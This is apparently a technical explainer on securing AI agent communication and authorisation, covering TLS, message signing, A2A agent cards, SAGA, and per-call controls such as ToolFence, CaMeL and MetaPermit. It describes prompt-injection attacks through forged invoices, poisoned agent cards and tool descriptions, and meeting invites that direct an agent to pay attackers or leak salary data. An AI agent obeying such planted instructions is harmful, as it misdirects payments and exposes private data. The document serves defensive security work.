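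An encrypted channel protects a single connection between two programs. A gateway that checks message content ends the client's connection, decrypts the request and opens a second connection to the payments server. Between the two connections, the request and its access token are unencrypted in the gateway's memory and perhaps in its logs. Anyone who controls the gateway can read the request, alter it or keep it for later use. The NSA points out that MCP cannot enforce or verify encryption and has no built-in way to detect an altered message.

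### Mutual TLS and workload identity

In ordinary TLS only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client presents one too, so the server can identify the calling program before reading any requests. Companies that issue and renew client certificates by hand tend to give them long lifetimes, and a thief who copies a private key can use it until the certificate expires.

SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, makes short lifetimes practical. It gives each workload (a running program, such as one agent) a name like `spiffe://company.example/accounts/invoice-orchestrator`. The orchestrator would get its certificate as follows:

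1. It asks a SPIFFE service on the same machine for an identity, without needing a password.
2. The service asks the operating system or container platform which user account the program runs under and which software image it started from.
3. If the answers match a rule that an administrator has registered, the service supplies a private key and a certificate containing the orchestrator's name.
4. The certificate expires soon, often within an hour, and the service replaces it before then.

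When the orchestrator connects, the payments server checks that the company's own certificate authority issued the orchestrator's certificate and that the certificate has not expired. It then looks for the orchestrator's name in its list of permitted callers.

The certificate identifies the program, not the employee it works for, so the access token is still necessary. Under RFC 8705, an extension to OAuth, the authorisation server can tie the token to the client's certificate by writing the certificate's fingerprint into the token. The payments server then accepts the token only over a connection made with the same certificate, so a thief who has copied only the token cannot use it.

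Mutual TLS also ends at the gateway. The payments server receives the gateway's certificate, and only a header that the gateway adds identifies the orchestrator. Two agents that run in one process share a certificate, so the certificate does not distinguish them. An orchestrator acting on a forged invoice still presents a valid certificate.

### Signing a message

A signature on the message stays with it through any number of gateways. The orchestrator computes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

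A signature covers exact bytes, but two programs can write the same JSON differently. One might put the amount before the account, or write 1840 instead of 1840.00. The orchestrator therefore puts the message into a standard form before signing it. RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, does this by sorting the fields by name, removing the spaces between them and writing numbers in a consistent format.

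The signature also has to cover the time, a unique number and the intended recipient. A signed payment could contain the following, although the field names here are only illustrative:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "method": "tools/call",
    "params": {
      "name": "pay_invoice",
      "arguments": {
        "supplier": "S-1042",
        "invoice": "2026-311",
        "account": "EXAMPLE-0417",
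        "amount": 1840.00,
        "currency": "EUR"
      }
    }
  },
  "created": "2026-12-01T10:00:00Z",
  "expires": "2026-12-01T10:02:00Z",
  "nonce": "EXAMPLE-RANDOM-7c41",
  "recipient": "https://payments.example/mcp",
  "key_id": "invoice-orchestrator-1"
}
```

The `nonce` is a random value that the orchestrator uses only once. If *m* is the whole object, *C* the conversion to standard form and *k* the orchestrator's private key, the signature is *s* = Sign(*k*, *C*(*m*)). The orchestrator sends *m* and *s*, and the payments server then takes these steps:

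1. It finds the public key registered under `key_id` and refuses the message if there is none.
2. It converts *m* to standard form and verifies *s*.
3. It confirms that `recipient` is its own address.
4. It confirms that the message has not expired, allowing a few seconds for differences between clocks.
5. It refuses the message if the nonce is on its list of recent ones, and otherwise adds it.

The server verifies the signature before it records the nonce, because otherwise a stranger could fill the list of recorded nonces with invented values. The server can delete a nonce once its message has expired, which keeps the list short.

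### A replayed payment

Suppose an attacker reads the gateway's logs and finds the request to pay 1,840 euros, together with its access token. The attacker opens a new TLS connection to the payments server and sends a copy. The new connection is properly encrypted, the access token is genuine and the arguments fit the schema. A server that relies on these checks pays twice. The signed fields stop the copy and the obvious variations on it:

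| What the attacker sends | With TLS and an access token | With the signed fields |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy after 30 seconds | Accepted | Refused, because the nonce is on the list |
| An exact copy after 20 minutes | Accepted if the access token is still valid | Refused, because the message has expired |
| A copy with a new nonce and expiry time | Accepted | Refused, because the signature no longer matches |
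| A copy to a subsidiary's payments server, with an access token for that server | Accepted | Refused, because the recipient is wrong |

Replay protection makes servers harder to run. If several copies of the payments server share the work, they also need to share the list of nonces, or an attacker could send the same message once to each copy. A shared list partly undoes the benefit of removing sessions from MCP.

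Signatures also do not prevent a double payment when the orchestrator retries after a lost reply, because the new request has a new nonce and a valid signature. The server still needs to check whether it has already paid the invoice.

In *How to enhance Agent2Agent (A2A) security* (2025), Red Hat recommends combining a nonce, a timestamp and a message authentication code to protect against replayed A2A tasks. A message authentication code works like a signature, but both sides hold the same secret key, so it cannot prove to an outsider which of them wrote the message. Red Hat considers a nonce alone a sound choice where all three would add too much overhead. A nonce is enough to catch accidental duplicates and exact copies, but an attacker who can read an unprotected message can usually also replace its nonce.

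### Support for signed messages in MCP and A2A

The NSA recommends putting signatures, expiry times and data for detecting replays inside the JSON of sensitive MCP messages. It says implementers can add these with existing libraries, but it names no published extension that does so. The agency based its guidance on the November 2025 version of MCP, which relies on TLS for message integrity. The payment request in the first section, which follows the July 2026 format, also has no signature, nonce or expiry time. A company can add such fields for its own agents and servers, but an outside vendor's server would not be set up to check them.

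A2A messages have no dedicated signature field either. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents, lists fields for identifiers, the sender's role, the content, metadata and extensions. Two companies could agree to carry a signature in an extension.

Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, a shopping agent signs its request to a merchant. The merchant rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and verifies the signature with the agent's public key. Visa states that a valid signature also shows the agent comes from a trustworthy source, but this is true only if someone vetted the agent before listing its key.

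### Agent cards in A2A 1.0

What A2A does sign is the Agent Card, the file in which an agent describes itself. The orchestrator would read the card of an outside invoice-reading agent before sending it any invoices. By convention the card is at `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the vendor's domain, and it might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Invoice reader",
  "description": "Extracts supplier, amount and account.",
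  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "https://invoices.vendor.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "extendedAgentCard": true },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "client-certificate": {
      "mtlsSecurityScheme": {
        "description": "Certificate from an approved company"
      }
    }
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["application/pdf"],
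  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "read-invoice",
      "name": "Read an invoice",
      "description": "Returns the payment details of one invoice.",
      "tags": ["invoices"]
    }
  ],
  "signatures": [
    {
      "protected": "<encoded header>",
      "signature": "<encoded signature>"
    }
  ]
}
```

The `securitySchemes` field in an agent's card lists the ways callers can authenticate. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows five: an API key, standard HTTP authentication, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect (a sign-in standard built on OAuth) and mutual TLS. The `securityRequirements` field specifies which of the listed methods a caller must use, and each skill can have its own requirements. The card should never contain credentials, which the caller obtains separately. The `extendedAgentCard` setting shows that the agent offers a fuller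 card to authenticated callers, so the vendor can keep some details out of the public one.

According to Ghumare, the signature field dates from version 0.3, and version 1.0 settled exactly how to compute and check a signature. The vendor proceeds as follows:

1. It leaves out the `signatures` field, which cannot cover itself, and any optional fields it has not set.
2. It converts the rest to the standard form of RFC 8785.
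3. It writes a header that names the signing algorithm and the key, and may add a web address where clients can find the public key.
4. It signs the header and the card together and adds the result to `signatures`.

The client repeats the first two steps on the downloaded card, obtains the public key and verifies the signature. Both sides must treat empty fields the same way, or a genuine card fails the check. A card can carry two signatures while its publisher switches keys.

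The specification requires the card to list the agent's name, version, interfaces and skills, but makes `securitySchemes`, `securityRequirements` and `signatures` optional. Clients should verify a signature before they trust a card, but they do not have to. In the agent framework AG2, signing and verification are separate settings, and a developer has to turn on each one. According to AG2's *Card Signing* documentation, someone who alters an unsigned card can send calls to another host, remove an authentication requirement or advertise abilities that the agent lacks.

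Clients that follow the standard can't even read many Agent Cards. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organisations that publish a card, and only ten publish one that these clients can read.

### What a card signature proves

The Agentic AI Foundation describes signed cards as a way to verify identity cryptographically. Ghumare more carefully says that a signature protects the card's integrity, and that the client must then decide whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. The distinction matters because the card's own header can supply the address of the public key. An attacker can therefore write a card, sign it with a new key and supply the matching address, and the signature will verify.

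Ghumare describes two attacks reported by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address that receives the work. A client that accepts only cards signed with the real vendor's key will reject the copy. In context poisoning, a card's descriptions or example prompts contain instructions aimed at the model that reads them. The harmful card will still have a valid signature if the vendor wrote those instructions or an attacker has taken over the vendor's signing key.

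A signature still helps a client decide whom to deal with. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, by the gateway vendor API7, recommends a policy on which issuers a client accepts, how it gets their keys, which algorithms it allows and what happens after a revocation. The company in the invoice example could accept cards only from vendors it has a contract with. If one of those vendors published a misleading card, the signature would be strong evidence of where the card came from, and the company could remove the vendor's key from its list.

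AGNTCY adds another layer by placing the Agent Card inside a signed credential called an Agent Badge. The badge ties the card to an identity the organisation already has, for instance with a login provider such as Okta. Any client can verify the badge without a prior relationship, but AGNTCY treats trust in the badge's issuer as a separate decision. This accountability works best when the vendor has a reputation to lose, and is much weaker if a dishonest publisher can soon return under a new name with a new key.

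### SAGA

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, address that weakness by tying every agent to a verified person. Their design, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, also lets an agent's owner decide who may contact it and how often. A central service called the Provider keeps a registry of users and agents. If the company and its invoice vendor both used SAGA, contact would work as follows:

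1. An employee of the vendor registers with the Provider, and an outside identity service confirms that the employee is a real person.
2. The employee registers the invoice agent, supplying its network address, its public keys, a batch of one-time public keys and a contact policy. The employee signs the address and the keys, and the agent keeps the secret halves.
3. The orchestrator, registered in the same way, asks to contact the invoice agent. If the policy permits it, the Provider hands over the agent's details and a single one-time key.
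4. The two agents connect by mutual TLS and derive a shared key. The invoice agent uses it to encrypt an access control token, which it sends to the orchestrator.
5. The orchestrator attaches this access control token to each request until it expires or reaches its limit. The Provider takes no part in the conversation.

The shared key comes from a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side combines its own secret with the other's public key and both reach the same result. If the invoice agent's one-time pair is (*a*, *A*) and the orchestrator's long-term pair is (*b*, *B*), with the secret first in each, then

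*K* = KDF(DH(*a*, *B*)) = KDF(DH(*b*, *A*)),

where KDF is a function that turns the result into an encryption key. The access control token is Enc*ₖ*(*N*, *T*₁, *T*₂, *Q*, *B*), that is, a random number, the times of issue and expiry, the maximum number of requests and the orchestrator's public key, all encrypted under *K*. Because *B* is inside, the invoice agent refuses the access control token if a different agent presents it.

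A contact policy consists of name patterns, each with a budget of one-time keys. The vendor might give `*@company.example:invoice-orchestrator` a budget of 10. If each access control token allows 50 requests, the orchestrator can make at most 500 before the vendor grants it more. When several patterns match, the most specific one applies, and a budget of −1 blocks an agent.

SAGA's guarantees depend on several assumptions. The Provider must follow the protocol, although it may try to learn from the data it sees. The identity checks on people must work, attackers must not be able to register agents under someone else's name, and the network must have its own protection against floods of traffic. Every agent also needs a public internet address, which many company agents do not have.

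Syros and colleagues tested eight attacks on SAGA, which stopped seven, including connections without a certificate, expired or stolen access control tokens, and contact that the policy forbids. In the eighth, a malicious agent with a valid access control token got through, and only the token's limits and a later block by the owner contained it. The researchers chose attacks that the protocol was designed to handle, so the tests are better evidence that the software follows its design than that it would withstand an inventive attacker. An agent can also give another agent its access by handing over all its secret keys, and that access lasts until the owner intervenes.

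The cost in time is small. For *m* requests, with *Q* requests allowed per access control token, the added delay is

(*R* + *t*) × ⌈*m*/*Q*⌉,

where *R* is the round trip to the Provider and *t* is the time for cryptography, about 7 milliseconds. With a round trip of 150 milliseconds, 100 requests would take an extra 1.57 seconds at ten requests per access control token, and 15.7 seconds at one. A larger *Q* saves time but lets a compromised agent carry on for longer.

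Syros and colleagues also ran three tasks with real language models and estimated the delay for agents in Asia and Europe and a Provider on the US west coast. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each task. That was 0.6 per cent of the total time when the agents compiled an expense report from emails and 0.05 per cent when they wrote a blog post together. The model's response time made up most of the total, so SAGA's share would rise with faster models.

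### A compromised registry

SAGA's strongest assumption is that the Provider is honest. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) examines what happens when this assumption fails. A compromised Provider can skip the identity check and admit users whom nobody can trace. It can also ignore an owner's order to revoke an agent while falsely confirming the revocation, let agents contact others against policy, and leak email addresses and login details. It cannot replace an agent's network address undetected, because the owner has signed the real one.

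The most thorough defence runs the Provider on several machines that must agree on every operation. Tolerating *f* malicious machines requires 3*f* + 1 in total, and the messages between them cut throughput to roughly 1 per cent of SAGA's for the most common requests. A lighter defence compares the Provider's network traffic with the changes in its database and keeps about 95 per cent of SAGA's throughput. In a third defence, users test the Provider with requests whose correct answers they know, such as trying to reach an agent they have just revoked. This keeps about 85 per cent of the throughput.

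Laws and colleagues derive how long the user tests take on average to expose a dishonest Provider:

*E* = *d* / (1 − (1 − *αq*)^*m*)

Here *d* is the time between rounds of tests, *m* is the number of tests per round, *α* is the probability that the Provider misbehaves on any one test, and *q* is the probability that a test detects misbehaviour when it occurs. With four tests every 15 seconds and perfect detection, a Provider that misbehaves 10% of the time is caught after about 44 seconds, and one that misbehaves 1% of the time is caught after a little over six minutes. The formula assumes that the Provider cannot recognise the testers and treats them like everyone else. A Provider that cheated only one chosen company would pass every test run by others. None of these defences stops a compromised Provider from leaking the data it holds.

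### End-to-end encryption for groups of agents

SAGA's agents connect to each other directly, so TLS alone keeps their conversation private. Larger groups of agents often exchange messages through a relay, which decrypts TLS traffic as a gateway does. End-to-end encryption also hides the content from the relay.

Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an internet standard published in 2023 as RFC 9420, gives groups whose membership changes shared keys for encrypting messages. It arranges the members as the leaves of a binary tree. Each branching point has a key pair whose secret only the members below that point know, and the group derives its message keys from a secret at the top. To replace its keys, a member changes those on its path to the top and encrypts the new secrets for the neighbouring branches. In a full tree of 1,024 agents this takes about ten encryptions, compared with 1,023 for sending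 a new key to every other member separately. The group also changes its keys whenever an agent joins or leaves, so a new agent cannot read earlier messages and a removed one cannot read later ones.

SLIM (Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging), the messaging system of the AGNTCY project, uses MLS in this way. Its relays read the routing information and pass on content they cannot decrypt. They can still see which agents communicate, when, and how much data they send. Each sender signs its messages, so one member cannot pose as another. A malicious member can still read everything the group receives.

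The main drawback of end-to-end encryption is that a gateway can no longer inspect message content. It can still limit the size and number of messages, but it cannot check a payment's arguments or look for injected instructions. The NSA advises organisations to log the exact parameters of every tool call and to inspect each tool's output before passing it on. With end-to-end encryption, only the agents at either end can do this. The traffic monitoring that Laws and colleagues propose has the same problem because it needs decrypted requests and responses.

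A company can move these checks to the receiving agent's machine, but an attacker who takes over that machine could disable them. It can also add the gateway to the group, which restores inspection but means messages can again leak from the gateway. A payment request rarely needs to be secret from the company's own gateway, so a signature usually suits it better. The gateway can still read the request, and the payments server can detect any change.

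## Deciding which calls an agent may make

The payments server can use a valid access token and signature to establish that the request to pay 1,840 euros came from the orchestrator and wasn't changed on the way. It still has to decide whether to make the payment. Under a simple rule, the server checks only who is asking, while under a stricter one it also checks the invoice and account in the request, or what the employee originally asked for. Stricter rules stop more misuse but are harder to write.

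### Roles

Role-based access control grants permissions to roles and roles to senders. It consists of three sets and two relations:

- *S* is the set of senders, such as agents and employees.
- *R* is the set of roles.
- *P* is the set of permissions, each for one kind of operation.
- *SR* ⊆ *S* × *R* states which senders hold which roles.
- *RP* ⊆ *R* × *P* states which permissions each role carries.

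A sender *s* may use a permission *p* if at least one role connects them:

allowed(*s*, *p*) ⇔ ∃ *r* ∈ *R*: (*s*, *r*) ∈ *SR* and (*r*, *p*) ∈ *RP*

The company in the invoice example might fill in the two relations like this:

| Role | Permissions (*RP*) | Senders who hold the role (*SR*) |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Read an invoice, look up a supplier | Sub-agent, orchestrator, employee 27 |
| Payer | Pay an invoice | Orchestrator |
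| Register editor | Change a supplier's account number | Employee 27 |

The sub-agent cannot make payments because it has only the reader role. The orchestrator can pay but cannot edit the supplier register, so a forged invoice cannot make it replace the account number on file.

Roles do not restrict a call's arguments. The genuine request pays invoice 2026-311 into the supplier's account and the forged one pays it into the attacker's, but both need only the permission to pay an invoice, which the orchestrator has. A separate role for each supplier would give the company hundreds of roles and still not restrict the account or amount. Roles also stay the same when an agent's reliability changes. Shi and colleagues point out that an agent keeps its full permissions after reading something that corrupts its plan.

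### Attribute rules and task rules

Attribute-based access control decides from properties of the sender, the resource, the operation and the circumstances. A rule for payments could be:

```text
allow pay_invoice if
  sender has the role payer
  and invoice.status  = "approved"
  and invoice.paid    = false
  and request.amount  = invoice.amount
  and request.account = supplier.account_on_file
```

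This rule blocks the forged request because the account does not match, and it also blocks a second payment of the same invoice. It works only if the agent cannot influence the values it relies on, so the server must read the account on file from the supplier register, not from the request. Some properties, such as the purpose of a call or whether untrusted text influenced it, are much harder to obtain reliably. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, warns that these values may come from the model that the rule is supposed to control.

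The attribute rule also allows the orchestrator to pay every approved invoice, even if the employee asked for only one. A rule written for a single task could name invoice 2026-311, fix its amount and account, and allow one payment. Someone or something would then have to turn each employee's ordinary-language request into a new rule.

Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines the approaches. The role sets an upper limit on the agent's permissions, a classifier selects the ones the current task needs, and company policy forbids certain combinations.

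### Scopes in MCP

For remote servers, MCP uses scopes, which are named permissions attached to an access token. The payments server's first refusal included the scope `invoices:pay`, so the client requested that one. If a refusal doesn't include a scope, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. That list should contain only the minimum for basic use. If a developer puts every scope in it, clients will request full access from the start.

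Suppose the orchestrator later tries to cancel a payment, which needs a second scope. The server replies:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="payments:cancel",
  resource_metadata="https://payments.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  error_description="Permission to cancel payments required"
```

The client then follows what Model Context Protocol calls the step-up flow:

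1. It reads the missing scope from the reply.
2. It combines that scope with those it requested before, here `invoices:pay` and `payments:cancel`. Otherwise the new access token would let it cancel payments but no longer make them.
3. It asks the authorisation server for an access token with the combined scopes, which may require the employee's consent.
4. It repeats the original call, and gives up after a few failures.

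The server should list all the scopes a call needs in one reply, so that the employee does not see several consent pages in a row. It may choose the scopes based on the call's arguments, for example by requiring an extra scope for payments above 10,000 euros. A client that acts without a user may attempt the step-up flow or abort.

The step-up flow lets an agent start with little authority, but the combined set of scopes only grows. An injected instruction can trigger a step-up request, and the employee's consent may then be the only check on it. Surapani and colleagues note that MCP's authorisation rules cover a single connection between client and server and do not represent the purpose of the task.

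### Permissions broader than the task

Scopes help only if servers define narrow ones and enforce them. The NSA found that servers that authenticate callers often don't enforce roles, so any caller with a valid credential may be able to create, read, change and delete data. The agency adds that MCP gives clients and servers no way to exchange role permissions when they connect.

The GitHub tool server that exposed private repositories had permission to do anything the user could do. The user was allowed to read the private repositories and publish in the public ones, so checking the user's role would not have helped. Limiting the server's permission to one named repository, or a rule against copying from private repositories to public ones, would have stopped the leak.

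Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built a tool that calculates the narrowest scopes for a task. They take each service's published list of scopes and the operations each scope permits. If one scope permits everything another does and more, it ranks above it. The agent submits its planned calls, and the tool solves

minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ, subject to Σ *x*ᵥ ≥ 1 for every planned call,

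where *x*ᵥ is 1 if the tool selects scope *v* and 0 if it does not. The first sum covers all scopes, and the second covers only those that permit the call in question. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope the agent does not already have. It keeps the user's real credentials to itself, checks each call against the approved scopes and forwards only those that fit. In tests on synthetic requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, this added 1 to 6 per cent to the running time.

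The narrowest scope is not always clear. One scope might permit reading a supplier's account number and address, and another the account number and past payments. Neither contains the other, so the choice depends on how the designer weights them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether the best solution is unique. Scope names can also be misleading, as in Microsoft's Outlook, where `Mail.ReadWrite` does not include everything that `Mail.Read` permits.

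Zhu and colleagues also used MiniScope to examine the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes permitting 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. It could change and delete emails, although the interface only offered to read them.

Even a perfect choice of scopes does not protect the invoice payment, because the same call with a different account number stays within the approved scope. MiniScope does not cover attacks of this kind.

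### ToolFence

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access when it happens. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that, by default, they control which tools an agent can use but do not authorise each call.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe a system that checks each call's arguments as well as its tool. Suppose the employee asks the orchestrator to pay 1,840 euros for invoice 2026-311 to the account in the supplier register. Before the orchestrator reads anything else, a separate language model turns this request into a list of permitted calls. That model sees only the request and a reviewed list of tools, so an injected instruction in an invoice or a tool description cannot reach it. Its entry for the payment could be:

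| Part of the call | What ToolFence permits |
|---|---|
| Tool | `pay_invoice` |
| Invoice and amount | The exact values in the employee's request |
| Account | The account field returned by the supplier lookup in this session |
| Payment note | Any text |
| Stage | After the supplier lookup |
| Budget | One use |

Li and colleagues call such an entry a capability. ToolFence keeps it in its own records, whereas a capability token is a signed credential that one agent can pass to another.

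The monitor that enforces the list is ordinary software without a language model. Its design is a guarded coloured Petri net, a model of a workflow in which each step has conditions that must hold before it can happen. When the orchestrator proposes a call *c*, the monitor looks for a matching capability *γ* and allows the call only if

StageOK ∧ ToolEffectOK(*c*, *γ*) ∧ BindOK(*c*, *γ*) ∧ uses left(*γ*) > 0.

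The monitor allows a call only if it comes at the right stage, uses the right tool for the right kind of effect, takes each sensitive argument from its permitted source, and has not reached its usage limit. If a forged invoice puts the attacker's account number into the orchestrator's context, the monitor refuses the payment because the number did not come from the supplier lookup.

The monitor reserves the single use before it sends the payment. If the payment succeeds, the use is gone, and if the payment definitely did not happen, the use becomes available again. If the reply is lost, the use stays reserved until someone finds out whether the payment went through. This prevents a retry from causing a double payment.

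The initial list may omit a legitimate step, such as a search for an older invoice. The monitor then blocks the call and passes the proposal to a second isolated model. If that model approves, ToolFence adds a narrow capability, and the orchestrator has to propose the call again.

Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with eleven other defences on four benchmarks. One of these defences is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. In CaMeL, a privileged model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any outside data. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text, and a special interpreter runs the program while tracking where each value came from. An instruction in an invoice therefore cannot add a step to the program. The results below are for the model Qwen3-max, in per cent:

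| Benchmark and attack | Attacks succeeding: no defence | CaMeL | ToolFence | Tasks completed without attack: no defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: text injected into tool results | 21.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 43.1 | 64.3 |
| ASB: injected text and poisoned memory | 40.2 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 71.5 | 45.3 | 67.2 |
| AgentLAB: attacks spread over many steps | 76.3 | 35.2 | 29.4 | 62.4 | 40.1 | 61.1 |
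| MCPTox: poisoned tool descriptions | 38.1 | 12.3 | 6.1 | 67.2 | 44.4 | 65.4 |

ToolFence also raised the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed under attack from 55.2 to 62.1 per cent. On 200 AgentDojo tasks, the average time was 6.31 seconds without a defence, 10.3 seconds with ToolFence (1.63 times as long) and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL (12.95 times as long). CaMeL is slower because it calls the model repeatedly to write and revise its program.

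The checks on arguments provide most of the protection. When Li and colleagues removed them in a test with Llama3.3-70B on ASB, attack success rose from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent. In another experiment, checking only the tool let through 254 of 285 unauthorised proposals, while the full set of checks let through five. The difference would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers had added wrong-stage and repeated calls to test the stage and budget checks. All five remaining failures came from one task in which the user had already been deceived and the request itself gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord, so checking where the value came from could not detect the fraud.

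Attacks spread over many steps remain a serious weakness, and 29.4 per cent of them succeeded on AgentLAB. The attacker plants instructions in several records so that a harmful action looks like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewing model may approve more than it should. AgentLAB's attackers finished writing their texts in advance, so an attacker who adapted to ToolFence might succeed more often.

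### MetaPermit

MetaPermit also uses a language model for interpretation and fixed rules for the decision, but the model describes every proposed call. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, have the model answer five questions, each with a short list of possible answers:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the user's goal clear?
- Does the action risk irreversible harm or the disclosure of private data?
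- Does the tool serve the user's goal?
- Does the user's request justify the arguments?

A fixed list of rules turns the answers into a decision. The system applies the first rule that matches and refuses the call if none does. For the forged invoice, the model should answer that a payment tool serves the goal but that the request does not justify the account. The system then refuses the call under a rule that matches those answers. The orchestrator receives the reason and can try again with the right account. The model answers the first two questions from the user's request alone, so text in an invoice cannot affect those answers.

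Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attack cases on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. With Qwen3-235B, 26.49 per cent of attacks succeeded without a defence, 0.46 per cent with CaMeL and none with MetaPermit. The agent completed 62.37 per cent of tasks under attack without a defence, 42.21 per cent with CaMeL and 50.13 per cent with MetaPermit. Most of the drop with MetaPermit came from the open-ended tasks. On AgentDyn's shopping tasks, the agent completed 45.11 per cent without a defence, 9.33 per cent with MetaPermit and none with CaMeL.

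Developers of competing systems produced both sets of CaMeL results. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier result in which CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks and used 2.8 times the usual number of model tokens. CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program in advance, so its results may depend heavily on the model.

### Fixed rules or a language model as judge

Fixed rules give the same answer every time, and an auditor can read them. Surapani and colleagues accept that training can make a model propose fewer unauthorised actions, but they object to giving a model the final decision because it follows a policy only with some probability and nobody can verify its behaviour against every possible input.

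One argument for using a model as judge is that rules are hard to write in advance. When Li and colleagues switched off the model that reviews missing permissions, task completion under attack fell from 44.3 to 35.8 per cent, below the 40.1 per cent of an agent with no defence, while attack success hardly changed. According to Ma and colleagues, commercial products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code already combine broad permission rules with a model's judgement of individual actions.

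Two experiments compared these hybrids directly with a model that judged every call:

| Test | Judge | Attacks succeeding | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence, Llama3.3-70B | Model alone | 7.0% | 42.0% |
| | ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| MetaPermit, MiniMax-M2.7 | Model alone | 0.61% | 41.96% |
| | MetaPermit | 0.20% | 45.66% |
| MetaPermit, Qwen3-235B | Model alone | 0.25% | 12.75% |
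| | MetaPermit | 0.00% | 29.25% |

The differences in security are small. ToolFence has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 1.8 times as long as running without a defence, compared with 3.6 times for the model alone. In the MetaPermit test with Qwen3-235B, the model alone prevented far more legitimate work.

A hybrid can still decide the same call differently from one run to the next, because a model supplies the input to its fixed rules. Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 calls 20 times. The model judging alone reached the same decision every time for 32 per cent of the calls, and MetaPermit did so for 42 per cent. The five answers that the model supplied to MetaPermit's rules were identical in all 20 runs for only 6 per cent of the calls, so the rules often produced the same decision from different answers.

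Models also tend to grant too much when they choose permissions. Zhu and colleagues gave five models the planned calls and the list of scopes, and asked for the smallest sufficient set. Commercial models such as GPT-5 found it in 70 to 83 per cent of cases, and open-weight models in 20 to 34 per cent. Newer models may choose better, but MiniScope calculates an exact answer for its chosen permission weights without using a model.

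For payments, this evidence favours fixed rules wherever a reliable record exists. The server can compare an account with the supplier register without interpretation. A model is more useful for working out which invoice the employee meant, as long as fixed rules limit what its answer can allow.

### Enforcement at a gateway or in each server

A company with many tool servers also has to decide where these checks run. In *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, Dhamsania (2026) argues for a gateway in any deployment with more than a handful of servers. When each server enforces its own rules, the quality of those rules depends on the server's developer. A gateway applies the same rules to every server, and it can store approved tool descriptions and raise an alarm when one changes.

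Dhamsania writes that Microsoft and the NSA independently reached the same conclusion, but the NSA's guidance is more cautious. The NSA mentions reverse proxies as one way to add controls and recommends a filtering proxy for outgoing connections. However, it describes MCP-aware security proxies as limited and still maturing, and advises care in using them for sensitive data.

Surapani and colleagues compare six places where a check can run:

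| Place | What the check can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | Tool name and arguments | Calls that take another route avoid it |
| In the orchestrator's software | The task, earlier steps and sub-agents | It works only within one framework |
| In a wrapper around the tool | The tool's arguments | It cannot see hidden side effects |
| At the gateway or tool server | The operation, its target and the access token | It may not know the task or what influenced the call |
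| In the sandbox | Files, network connections and processes | It cannot judge whether a payment is legitimate |
| In the service behind the tool, such as a bank | The operation and its target | It often sees only who holds the credential |

A gateway and an orchestrator can check different things about an agent's call. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to email the user's salary details to an outside address. A gateway in front of the email service can check that the access token is valid and that the recipient is external. Without more information, it has to block every external email or let this one through. The orchestrator's software can check that the user asked only for a summary and that the address came from an invitation. But if a sub-agent calls the email service directly, only a check at the service can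 stop the call.

Anyone who takes over a gateway gains influence over every server behind it. A local tool server normally sends nothing through a network gateway, so it needs its own checks.

In the invoice example, the gateway could decide which agents may call `pay_invoice` and could record every attempt. The payments server should compare the account with the register, because it has the data to do so. It should also accept connections only from the gateway, so that agents cannot bypass the gateway's rules.

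### Human approval

The joint government guidance would normally require a person to approve a payment. Zhu and colleagues found four approaches to approval in use in 2025. Claude required approval for every call to a tool server that the user had added. Codex required it only for risky actions such as network access. Connectors for services such as Gmail required it once, when the user connected them. Agents that people built themselves often required no approval.

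Frequent permission requests can lead people to approve them without reading. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of an automatic permission mode for Claude Code as evidence that users accept the vast majority of prompts. Most requests are probably legitimate, so high acceptance alone does not prove carelessness, but a person who almost always clicks "allow" may easily miss a request that should be refused.

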